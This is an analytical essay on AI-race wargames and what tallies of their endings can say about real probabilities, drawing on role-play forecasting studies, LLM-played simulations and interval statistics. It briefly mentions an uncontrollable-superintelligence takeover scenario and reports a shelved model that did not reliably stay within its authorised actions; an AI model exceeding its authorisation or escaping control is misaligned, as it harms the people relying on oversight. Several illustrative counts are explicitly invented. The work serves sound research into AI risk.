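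- In "Hyperpower", one actor has the only superintelligence and can control it.
- In "Hypercompetition", two or more actors have superintelligences that they can control.
- In "Rogue ASI", nobody can control one or more of the superintelligences.

These correspond fairly closely to unipolar, multipolar and AI takeover endings. The workshop produced no frequencies because the participants started with these outcomes and discussed what governments should do about them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the scenarios to bring out neglected risks, including some that might look unlikely, so the share with a single dominant actor, one in five, isn't an estimate of how likely that outcome is.

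None of the five scenarios ends in agreement. Instead, international cooperation is the recommended response to all three superintelligence scenarios. This suits a workshop for policymakers, who want to know what to aim for, but it treats agreement, unlike dominance, as something governments can choose. In an open-ended game, players would have to find out whether a treaty was possible.

The recommendations show how broadly participants understood the danger of a single winner. They called for safeguards against a chief executive and a few allies taking control of a company's AI, against one leader or faction taking control of a country's, and against one country dominating the world. They also suggested arms-control agreements and agreed procedures for sabotage and retaliation, so that an attempt to stop a rival would be less likely to start a war by accident. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't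 say how many participants supported each idea.

### A wargame for animal advocates that did reach an ending

One exercise on a specialised subject did continue to an ending. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal-welfare movement met in Warsaw to test whether their strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the game, which its organisers adapted from the AI Futures Project's exercise. Over three hours and four rounds, pairs of players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners and others.

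The game began in January 2029, with China introducing an AI system for intensive chicken farming at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI. The organisers therefore decided who would be first and when, but the players still had two rounds to decide what would follow.

In one exercise, the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. China made more of its own chips and signed a deal with the European Union for components. The rivals agreed to pause AI development, but the pause soon collapsed. By the last round, China was stockpiling food for a war, and countries were forming blocs for what looked like the start of a third world war.

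The game stopped with several actors holding power and no agreement in force between the rivals, which answers the two questions used to classify endings. America got AGI first, but nothing in the account suggests it could stop China from fighting. Another round might have ended in American dominance or in a war that left nobody able to govern.

Power did become more concentrated inside the United States. Vegan employees at a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and at first the strike worked. Once the company had AGI, it no longer needed them, and the government ordered it to fire them. Some campaigning organisations also lost their tax-exempt status. A tally of only the balance between countries would not show that workers and charities had become much less able to resist their government and employers.

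An earlier version of the game, played at another conference, had also ended with the United States and China close to war. Two matching endings are interesting but weak evidence, because a game that ended that way 22% of the time would do so twice in a row in about one of every 20 pairs. The two games also weren't independent tests, since they shared an organiser, rules from the AI Futures Project and a story about animal welfare.

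Sentient Futures says the results aren't a prediction and depend on how well players could imagine the people they represented. Next time, it would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. That change might well produce fewer wars, simply because players would have less time to start them.

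## How well role-play and wargames have predicted real decisions

Role-play has sometimes predicted real decisions better than experts could, although organisers of AI games often say that their games aren't predictions. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose executives acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. The executives ignored the result because it contradicted their own beliefs. A manager later said that the role-play had "already foretold the future".

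Companies probably talk less about role-plays that misled them than about ones that worked, so a single success story is weak evidence that the method works. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested how often role-play gets the answer right, using real conflicts that had already ended.

### Eight real conflicts

Green built on the work of J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Role Playing* (2001), Armstrong reports that role-playing groups reached the real decision in 56% of 143 attempts across five situations, while people who only read about the conflicts picked it in 16% of 172 attempts.

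In Green's role-plays, each player read a description of one role and then a description of the conflict, usually with the names disguised. The group acted out the dispute until it reached a decision or ran out of time, generally within an hour, and then matched its result to one of a list of possible decisions. In a nurses' strike, for example, two players represented the union, two represented management and one was a mediator. The two sides had to accept the mediator's help if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes. Other people read the same material and chose the decision they thought most likely, without role-playing. Some were students and others were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices.

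The first study covered six conflicts. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped one of them and added three. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision and the percentage expected from random guessing.

| Conflict | Random guess | Students judging | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
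| Artists demand financial support from their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners dispute revenue shares | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker proposes selling through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers decide whether to buy new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
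| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play predicted decisions more accurately than the game theorists did in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about 0.4% of the time. The most common role-play result matched the actual decision in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists.

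Few people expected this. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guess was 40% for role-play by novices and 50% for game theorists.

In the conflict that Green dropped, a drug company had to decide what to do about one of its products. The role-players all played members of the company's board, and nobody represented consumers or the regulator. Game theorists predicted the decision 84% of the time and role-players 76%. Green suggests this was because the company was dealing with an anonymous market and behaved like a self-interested firm in a textbook. Some decisions in an AI race, such as whether to launch a profitable product, may be similar, and role-play may have no special advantage in predicting them.

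### Why acting works better than imagining

Later experiments help explain role-play's advantage. Green and Armstrong (*Role thinking*, 2009) asked people to put themselves in each party's position and predict the decision without acting out the roles. Across nine conflicts, students got 33% right and naval postgraduates 31%, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. Groups that acted out the roles got 60% right.

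The benefit therefore seems to come from the interaction. A person thinking alone may predict that management will make a reasonable offer and the nurses will accept it. In a role-play, the people playing the nurses may find the offer insulting, and management then has to deal with their anger.

Roles can also change how people interpret the same facts. Green summarises an experiment on a legal dispute by Babcock and colleagues. They told half the participants that they would represent the complainant and half that they would represent the defendant, then gave everyone the same briefing. Each group's estimates of a fair judgement favoured its own side.

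These findings make the format of an AI game important. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise have live opponents, so they resemble the method that worked. In RAND's "Day After AGI" games, the players form an American committee and nobody plays China. They can react to one another, but predicting China's response is closer to imagining a role, which worked little better than guessing.

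### Doubts about the experiments

The 105 role-play forecasts covered only eight conflicts. Green acknowledges that he can't show these are representative and that he may have favoured conflicts with plenty of available information. Almost all the evidence also comes from two collaborators, Green and Armstrong. Green's first paper reused Armstrong's role-play results for four of its six conflicts, so their findings overlap considerably.

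The evidence that role-play predicts better than game theory is weaker than the evidence that it predicts better than guessing. Green emailed 558 addresses and received completed questionnaires from 21 game theorists, who spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict on average. There is no evidence that they built formal models. Role-play therefore beat the informal judgement of a small group of volunteers, and a formal game-theoretic analysis might have done better. According to a blog summary, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), the economist Gary Bolton argued that designing a good role-play requires some knowledge of game theory. If so, the two methods are partly complementary.

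All the forecasters chose from a list of three to six decisions, and for six of the eight conflicts, Green and Armstrong drew up the list after the conflict was over. Every method used the same list, so the comparison between them was fair. But the 62% is hard to apply to live conflicts, because a forecaster might leave the real outcome off the list.

Even with the list of options, people disagreed about what counted as a correct answer. Green asked five raters to score how useful each option would have been as a forecast. For three of the eight conflicts, most raters thought that none of the options fully matched what had happened. One rater considered the option for the nurses' settlement too vague. Role-play still averaged 6.6 out of 10 on this measure, compared with 4.3 for game theorists and 4.1 for random choices. People will probably disagree much more about whether an alliance holding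 advanced AI counts as one actor.

### From one decision to a whole race

The Euphrates dispute is the conflict most like an AI race. In 1975, Syria began filling a reservoir behind a new dam, which reduced the flow into Iraq. Both countries massed troops on the border, and Saudi Arabia tried to mediate. Nine of the ten role-play groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more water, but so did six of the eight game theorists, so the outcome may have been fairly easy to foresee.

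It was also a single decision, whereas a game about an AI race covers a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Suppose that an ending depends on five decisions in a row and that role-play predicts each one correctly 62% of the time, regardless of how the earlier ones went. It would get all five right only 9% of the time. Guessing, with a 28% chance on each, would get all five right about 0.2% of the time. Role-play would still be far better than chance, but it would usually be wrong about the path. It could be right about the ending more often, because different paths can lead to the same ending.

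Armstrong found that role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict are responding to a large change. Advanced AI would be a large change, but Intelligence Rising has four teams and the AI Futures Project's exercise has more. Armstrong did not test role-play on a conflict in which alliances could form and break up over a decade.

The players in these experiments also responded to real facts, such as Syria's dam and Iraq's dependence on the river. In an AI game, the designers invent the most important facts, such as how easily one side can steal the other's research or how persuasive an AI system is. Players might react exactly as real leaders would and still reach the wrong ending because the real technology turns out differently.

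Running the game many times solves only part of this problem. Green's groups were individually right about 62% of the time, but their most common prediction was right for seven conflicts because the wrong groups didn't all agree with one another. The exception was the artists' protest, in which the government gave in. Only four of the 14 groups predicted this, and the most common result was a different, though similar, settlement. More groups of the same kind would probably have produced the same error. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising shared a set of rules, three facilitators and a fairly narrow range of players, so any mistake built into those would recur across games.

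### What wargamers claim for their games

Professional wargamers generally make more modest claims than Green and Armstrong. Peter Perla, whose book *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) is a standard introduction to the field, describes a wargame as an exercise in human interaction and argues that no two games can be the same. On that view, what players learn about their choices and the reasons behind them matters much more than the final score.

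Rubel (2006), then chairman of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that games can produce valid knowledge for planning and decisions, but also "valid-looking garbage". He believes certain principles can help users tell the two apart, but that wargaming must become a profession to deserve the confidence people already place in its results.

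Political scientists have proposed a third use. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, argue that games can provide data on events that are too rare or too secret to study directly. Nuclear crises, for example, have been very rare. The three researchers also argue that games have more ecological validity than many other methods, meaning that people make decisions in conditions closer to real ones. Researchers can run new games or study the records of old ones.

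Games can provide useful research data even if they are poor forecasts. For example, if rivals kept an agreement in 15 of 20 games with inspections and five of 20 without them, the difference would suggest that inspections help. Real governments might be much less cooperative than the players, so the real chances could be far from 75% and 25%. But the comparison could still correctly show that inspections help.

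The record-keeping this requires is uncommon. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, describe the communities around wargames as "guild-like" and say they have often resisted advances in social science. That may partly explain why AI race games have no published tallies, though small budgets and confidential clients are equally plausible explanations.

### The Taiwan series

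*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) reports the outcomes of a well-known wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but all three suffered heavy losses. China won in a scenario where Taiwan fought alone.

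Cancian and colleagues began with a base case that used the assumptions they thought most likely, then changed the assumptions to see which mattered. They state the main result as what happened in "most scenarios" and don't convert the number of victories into a probability that Taiwan would survive. They were right not to, because most of the 24 games departed from the base case on purpose, so the percentage of wins would depend on how many pessimistic games the designers chose to include.

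Because the series links outcomes to their assumptions, a reader who thinks Japan would stay out of the war can look for the games in which it did little. The published material on Intelligence Rising doesn't let readers match an ending to the conditions of the game that produced it.

However, nobody can check the published CSIS results against real events, as Green did with his, because China hasn't invaded Taiwan. The results depend on many judgements about how well missiles, ships and aircraft would perform. Those judgements are at least based on existing weapons and past wars, whereas designers of AI games have to estimate the abilities of machines that don't exist yet.

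### Experts and students

Green's role-players were mostly university students, and better-qualified players might have predicted more accurately. For the nurses' dispute, he formed two groups from people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Neither group had reached an agreement after an hour and a half. When asked what would have happened if they had continued, both chose the real decision. In all, 18 of the 22 groups that played this dispute were right.

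In eight of the 17 groups for the steel company, Green gave the chairman's role to a "natural leader" and the financial or planning roles to people with quantitative skills. Five of these eight groups were right, as were five of the other nine. With so few groups, a modest benefit from better casting could easily have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

Expertise doesn't seem to help much when people forecast by judgement alone, without role-playing. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2007), Green and Armstrong compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

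Some people will play an AI race game better than others because it takes knowledge that Green's students didn't need. They received a short description containing the necessary facts, and mainly had to react to one another as people do. Players in an open-ended AI game also have to think of possible moves and know roughly what those moves could achieve. If a student playing the President doesn't know that export controls on chips are an option, the game will make the United States look more helpless than it is.

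The Euphrates result offers some reassurance about Western players who have to represent China. The students weren't Iraqi or Syrian officials and didn't know which countries they represented, but they usually reached the outcome that actually occurred. In that dispute, what each government stood to gain or lose apparently mattered more than its culture or ideology. Whether this is also true of the Chinese leadership and AI is unknown, and one ten-group experiment about water is too little evidence to tell.

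### Human players and language models

Language models make it possible to run a game thousands of times, which would solve the shortage of runs. Jacquelyn Schneider, in an interview with the Hoover Institution, defines a wargame as having human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario, so a game played only by models wouldn't qualify. It might still be useful if the models behaved like the people they replaced.

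*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with those of language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed considerably overall, but the models differed in individual actions and could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the imaginary players got along implausibly well. Describing those players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the simulated teams' decisions.

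The last finding is an especially serious problem for AI race games, where a cautious president and a reckless one should produce different endings. If a model can't play the two differently, a thousand runs will mostly repeat the model's default behavior.

The choice of model affects those habits. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for the intelligence agencies. In the project's tests, a small model, Mistral 7B, often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when this didn't fit its assigned role. A larger model, GPT-3.5, did so less. An organiser who used the smaller model for every team might therefore get more games that end in agreement, for reasons unrelated to AI races.

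More runs wouldn't correct this. With 1,000 runs, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about three percentage points, but it measures how consistently the model produces agreements, not whether governments would sign them.

Models can also influence games that people play. In April 2025, Brennan and colleagues gave six human players AI assistants with different temperaments, including a "Pacifist" and an "Aggressor". Three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Such suggestions could make up for players' lack of expertise. But if every team in a race game consulted the same model, the teams might think alike, and separate games would be less independent of one another.

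These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may represent roles much better, but that needs testing. Agreement with human players would be only partial evidence, because nobody knows what real leaders would have done in Lamparth and colleagues' fictional crisis, and the human teams could have been wrong too. A stronger test would give models the disguised conflicts that Green used and compare the models' choices with what happened, though a modern model might recognise some conflicts from its training data.

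### Game patterns and real events

Events since 2024 offer a limited check on the AI games. The last of the 43 Intelligence Rising games took place in July 2024, four months before the US presidential election. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported that agreements in those games often suffered when a Republican president replaced a Democrat, and that governments sometimes took strong action on AI safety early in a game and then moved on to other goals. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI.

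The event fits both patterns, but it is weak evidence that the games can predict decisions. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order, so anyone who had read it could have made the same prediction. Green's experiments were persuasive because role-play predicted decisions that other people missed. A pattern from an AI game also needs to predict something that people would otherwise miss, and "technology companies will race one another" doesn't, because they were already racing when the games took place.

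The designers have had to revise some of their expectations. When they created the structured game in 2019, they saw talented researchers gathering at one company, DeepMind, and built the game around competition for talent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues now say that the rise of competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic has challenged a pure winner-takes-all view, and that computing power has become a dominant factor. The game combines researchers, data and computing power in one score, so it can't easily show what happens when one side has the best researchers and the other has the most computing power.

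Two of the most common patterns in the games are hard to check against real events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the theft of AI models or research secrets one of the most common things they saw in any game. A successful real theft may stay secret for years, so a lack of public cases wouldn't prove the games wrong. Broken agreements are also hard to check, because the United States and China have no binding treaty to slow down or share the most advanced AI, so neither has had one to break.

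The clearest apparent conflict between the games and real decisions is over caution. No team in the 43 games delayed RTAI over imminent safety concerns, but OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to the report.

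If the report is accurate, a leading developer will sometimes give up a planned release for safety reasons while competitors continue. That is evidence against interpreting the games to mean that companies release every model as soon as it is ready. But the shelved model wasn't equivalent to RTAI, the game's final technology. OpenAI could keep selling its earlier models and release a safer version later, whereas a team that holds back RTAI on the last turn may lose to a rival and has no later turn in which to recover.

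Deployment also means something different in the game, where a team deploys its final system and then rolls for safety. A real company can keep a model from the public and still use it internally, for example to speed up its own research. In a close race, that internal use might matter more than the release, so a company that shelves a product doesn't necessarily give up an advantage.

Some of the caution in real decisions may come from pressures that players don't feel. A company that releases an unsafe model can face lawsuits, investigations, angry customers and resignations, even if it remains ahead. If those pressures would still restrain developers when the prize was much larger, the games make developers look more reckless than they would be.

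This one case is weak evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The first would delay even RTAI if it seemed unsafe, while the second would delay ordinary products but always deploy RTAI. If the first kind had a 90% chance of shelving an ordinary model that did badly in safety tests and the second had a 60% chance, seeing one shelved would raise the probability of the first kind from 50% to 60%. Much stronger evidence would be a developer choosing to wait when it had a system close to RTAI and knew that a rival was about to finish its own.

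## What a tally of endings could say about real probabilities

A reader would need to make two inferences to get a forecast from a published list of endings. The first is from the games that people happened to play to how often the game tends to produce each ending. The second is from the game to how likely each outcome is in the real world. Standard statistics can deal with most of the first inference but very little of the second.

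No such list is available, so every count of dominant-actor endings below is invented. The numbers of games, facilitators and completed forms are the real figures for Intelligence Rising.

### From 43 games to the game's own frequency

Suppose that 4 of the 43 games, or 9%, ended with one dominant actor. That figure would accurately describe those 43 games, but it would be only a rough estimate of how often Intelligence Rising ends this way in general, which is what most readers would want to know. Another 43 groups might have produced two such endings, or eight.

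Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the game's true frequency about 95% of the time if people repeated the whole series again and again. The textbook formula is

p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of games, p is the share with the ending in question, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it gives 1% to 18%.

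This formula works badly for rare events. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that when the true share is 0.5%, the formula's 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. If an ending never occurs in 43 games, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the ending is impossible.

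The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids these problems better:

(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

X is the number of games with the ending. With X = 4 and n = 43, the first part is 12.6% and the second is 9.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 4% to 22%. Brown and colleagues recommend this formula, or a similar Bayesian one, for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which gives nearly the same result here, 3% to 22%.

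The Intelligence Rising study reports one actual count, which is that no team delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns. If each of the 43 games was one chance to delay, the upper end of the Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), or 8%, so a count of zero is still compatible with a team delaying in one game out of 12. The number of chances is approximate because facilitators offered the choice in almost all games, and several teams sometimes deployed in the same game.

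### Games that share a facilitator

These intervals treat the 43 games as independent, like coin tosses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give a good reason to doubt this. As both designers and facilitators, they acknowledge "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". If one facilitator thinks a large cyberattack would cripple a country and another thinks the victim would soon recover, the first will probably see more games end with a dominant actor, whoever is playing.

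Researchers in medicine and education often face the same problem, because patients at one clinic share its doctors and students in one seminar share a teacher. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that confidence intervals are generally too narrow when analysts ignore such clusters. In the extreme case, where everyone in a cluster is identical, measuring more than one person from each cluster adds nothing, and the equivalent for Intelligence Rising would be a sample of three.

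The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how far a series has moved towards that extreme. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the share of all variation in results that lies between clusters. A value of 0 means that the facilitator makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that the facilitator determines everything. Analysts then calculate a number called the design effect, for which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula:

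design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of games per facilitator, 43/3 or about 14.3. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 3.7. Dividing 43 by 3.7 gives an effective sample of about 12 games, which widens the interval around the same 9% to 2–37%. The table shows other values.

| Correlation within facilitators | Effective number of games | 95% interval around 9% |
|---|---|---|
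| 0 | 43 | 4% to 22% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 3% to 26% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 2% to 30% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 2% to 37% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1% to 51% |

Nobody has measured the correlation for AI race games. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in practice lie between 0.00 and 0.20, though the range is very wide. A facilitator who decides the result of every contested move may influence the ending more than a teacher influences exam marks, which suggests a value above 0.2. Dice and new players in each game suggest a lower value. Even complete records wouldn't establish the correlation, because three facilitators are too few to show how much facilitators in general differ.

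The formula is also only approximate here. The three facilitators ran different numbers of games and sometimes worked together, so their clusters are unequal and overlap. A more cautious calculation uses the size of the largest cluster, Avin's 20 games, instead of the average cluster size. This reduces the effective sample to nine and widens the interval to between 1% and 42%.

Running more games with the same three facilitators would barely increase the effective sample. Its limit is the number of facilitators divided by the correlation, which is 3/0.2, or 15. Running 430 games instead of 43 would therefore raise it only from about 12 to about 15. If 43 different people each ran one game, the effective sample would be 43.

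The problem is much larger with language models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers 3,604 simulated games about a dispute over Greenland, with 108,120 recorded actions. Only eight models played them, and according to the paper, these aren't a random sample of all possible models. If the correlation within each model were 0.2, the 3,604 games would provide about as much information as 40 independent ones about how language models in general behave. The large number of games does allow precise estimates of how those eight models behave.

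The same distinction applies to Intelligence Rising. A narrower interval is enough for predicting the next game that Avin, Fox or Gruetzemacher runs, but estimating what the rules produce when any competent person runs the game requires the wider one.

### What the missing records allow

Facilitators completed a form for only 17 of the 43 games. If 2 of those 17 ended with a dominant actor, the rate would be 12%, with a Wilson interval of 3% to 34%. That interval would apply to all 43 games only if the 17 resemble the other 26, and they may not. Facilitators might be more likely to write up a spectacular game, or less likely to if it ran late.

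It is possible to drop that assumption altogether. At one extreme, none of the 26 undocumented games ended with a dominant actor, and at the other, all of them did. If N is the number of games, d the number with records and a the number of recorded games with the ending, the limits are

lowest share = a/N

highest share = (a + N − d)/N

In this example, the share could be as low as 2/43 (5%) or as high as 28/43 (65%). This range contains every answer that the records leave open and, unlike a confidence interval, has no probability attached to it. Its width is 26/43, or 60 percentage points, whatever the 17 forms contain, so better forms for the same games wouldn't narrow it.

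Additional records would narrow the range. Facilitators wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games, or roughly 11. If all of those reports covered games without a form and made the ending clear, the number of unknown endings would fall from 26 to 15 and the range would narrow to 35 points. Some of the reports probably cover games that already have a form, so the improvement would be smaller.

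The upper limit of 65% is hard to believe, because the facilitators were present at all 43 games and would surely have noticed if the 26 undocumented ones had all ended in domination. A more moderate assumption is that the undocumented games ended in domination at between half and twice the rate of the documented ones, which would put the share across all 43 between 8% and 19%. This narrower range depends on that assumption, which only the facilitators are in a position to judge.

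The three facilitators could also fill many of the gaps. Working from memory and using written definitions, each could classify the games they ran and say how confident they were. Memories of a game from 2020 may be poor, but at least two of the facilitators were present at ten of the games, so they could check their memories by classifying those games separately and comparing answers.

### What has to be true outside the game

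Suppose the facilitators recovered every record and everyone agreed that 9% of Intelligence Rising games end with a dominant actor. That figure would be a good estimate of the real probability only if the starting leads were realistic, the players chose as real leaders would, the facilitators judged the outcomes of moves soundly, and the result did not depend on when play stopped.

A classification Rubel borrows from John Hanley's work on the theory of wargaming helps explain why these conditions are so demanding. Under stochastic indeterminacy, people know the starting conditions but chance affects what follows. Under strategic indeterminacy, the result depends on the independent choices of competing players. Structural indeterminacy is worse, because people understand important parts of the problem too poorly to describe it either way.

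An AI race involves chance, choices and structural factors. In a game, the dice and the players' choices vary from run to run, so a long series shows how much they matter. The structural factors don't vary, because the designers build one answer about them into the rules, and confidence intervals calculated from the results don't account for an error in that answer.

Unrealistic starting leads can distort behaviour as well as results. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links players' choices about safety to their position in the race, their opponent's behaviour and momentum from the first round. If this also happens in tabletop exercises, a game that starts one country too far behind will make that country both less likely to win and more reckless. The evidence is preliminary because the race was short and stylised and, by the paper's own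 account, the central findings came from exploratory analyses that weren't preregistered.

A list of endings would not show how the players influenced them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people with technical backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. A series played mostly by engineers could therefore end differently from one played mostly by diplomats under the same rules. Ellison and Shepherd, in *Might Wargaming be Another Instance*, describe wargames as immersive thought experiments in which players draw on their own knowledge and experience, so on their view a tally of endings partly reflects what the players can imagine.

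Role-play was accurate in the experiments described earlier, which is some reassurance, but those experiments covered single decisions. Rubel quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke as saying that nobody can reproduce the strain on a commander who has to make decisions in combat. The same is presumably true of a president who has hours to decide whether to bomb a data centre.

Using language models as players adds a problem that is smaller with human groups. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of models playing simplified AI races, found that a model can recall the rules correctly and still lose track of the state of the game. Presenting the game in an equivalent form could also change what the models did later. If the frequency of an ending depends on how the instructions are worded, it is a poor guide to anything outside the game.

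Adjudication can go wrong without anyone noticing. Rubel calls defects that corrupt a simulation's chain of cause and effect "game artifacts". For example, if an umpire looks up the result of a battle in the wrong table, every later decision responds to something that shouldn't have happened. He warns against excusing such errors as the "fog of war". Real commanders do make mistakes when they lack information, but a mistake caused by a faulty display or a misread rule is evidence only about the game.

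In the game that China won by cyber power, the Alphabet player misunderstood secret actions. A real company probably wouldn't make that mistake, since it would know how to keep a project quiet. An analyst should arguably give that game's ending less weight in a tally, or at least mark it.

The stopping point can affect the result as much as anything the players do. Apart from the effect of long turns, calculated earlier, stopping early can hide which side would have won after a joint finish. Suppose that, besides the four games with a dominant actor, 20 of the 43 ended in joint finishes. If another year of play would have led one side to defeat the other in a quarter of those 20, the share with a dominant actor would be nine in 43, or 21%, instead of 9%. Both figures are correct, but the 9% only describes the games when they stopped, so someone thinking about the long-run balance of power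 needs the 21%.

### Why ten reruns are not ten pieces of evidence

A reader who doubts that these conditions hold can still learn something from a game. The amount depends on how much more likely the game's result is in a world where one actor will really come to dominate than in a world where none will. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and it changes a prior estimate as follows:

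new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a real AI race will end with one dominant actor. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. A team then builds a game that ends with one dominant actor. The designers understand the world a little better than chance, so their game had a 50% chance of ending this way if the real race will too, and a 40% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 50/40, or 1.25. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.83, so the reader's estimate should rise from 40% to 45%.

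The team plays the same game nine more times and gets the same result each time. It would be a serious mistake to count all ten results as independent evidence. If the first game ended in domination because the rules made cyberattacks too powerful, the other nine probably did too. Reruns show what the design produces, but they give little evidence about whether the design is right. A reader who treated the results as independent would raise the ratio to 1.25 to the tenth power, or 9.3, and the estimate to 86%.

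The ten results still provide some evidence, because each new group of players adds information about how people behave. If together they counted as much as two independent results, the estimate would reach 51%. Five matching results from games designed by teams that shared no assumptions would raise it to 67%, with the same ratio of 1.25 for each.

Fully independent designs will be hard to find. Sentient Futures adapted its animal-welfare game from the AI Futures Project's exercise, so similar endings in the two are weaker evidence than they seem. Designers who never meet may still have read the same forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop and run role-plays about AI futures and share their lessons, so that people can compare results across teams and contexts.

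Some results deserve almost no weight. If a game with two-year turns would show a joint finish whether or not the real leader was six months ahead, the likelihood ratio for a joint finish is close to 1. Seeing that result should then barely change the estimated odds that the leader is six months ahead, however often the organisers repeat the game.

A reader can use the invented 9% in a similar way. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the game represents the world well enough for its frequency to apply, and an 80% chance that it is uninformative, in which case they keep their original estimate of 40%. Their combined estimate is 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 40%, or about 34%.

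The interval adjusted for facilitators runs from 2% to 37%. If the game's true frequency were at the low end, the combined estimate would be 32%, and at the high end it would be 39%. Years of extra play could therefore change this reader's estimate by only a few points. But a reader with 80% confidence in the game would reach 15% from the same tally. The two readers disagree mostly about the game's design, so evidence about the design would help them more than another 43 games.

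### What games can show without a probability

Many wargamers would object that nobody should want a forecast from a game, and Rubel largely agrees. He describes knowledge from games as "indicative", meaning that a game at its best can indicate what might happen and how certain causes may lead to certain effects. He argues that this is valuable when a problem is too complex or too poorly understood for more exact tools.

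His examples show how much a single game can reveal. In one joint wargame, the American armed services discovered that none of them had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. Each might have assumed that another service was doing so. In a homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it would get federal help only if it formally requested it. Neither lesson depended on how often an outcome occurred, and both organisations could check the facts afterwards.

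AI race games can reveal similar gaps. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in AI research late in a game while the other leads in cyber power. Separate analysts of AI research and hacking might each make a sensible forecast but miss that a lead in cyber power can cancel a lead in research. A government could respond by checking its own labs' security, even without knowing how many games were decided by a theft.

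A single run can also show that the rules allow a particular path to an ending. In one run, China won by cyber power alone, although a player might have assumed that nobody could dominate without first building RTAI. This doesn't show that the same could happen in the real world, but it raises specific questions that specialists can examine, such as whether a country could hide a large cyber force or keep it working through a nuclear attack.

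For some decisions, a very rough probability is enough. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 100 if one actor came to dominate. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of domination is above 1%, so a government needn't know whether the true figure is 2% or 37%. If the precaution cost 10, the threshold would be 10% and the difference would matter. Cheap measures, such as an emergency line between governments, are therefore easier to justify from games than expensive ones, such as nationalising an industry.

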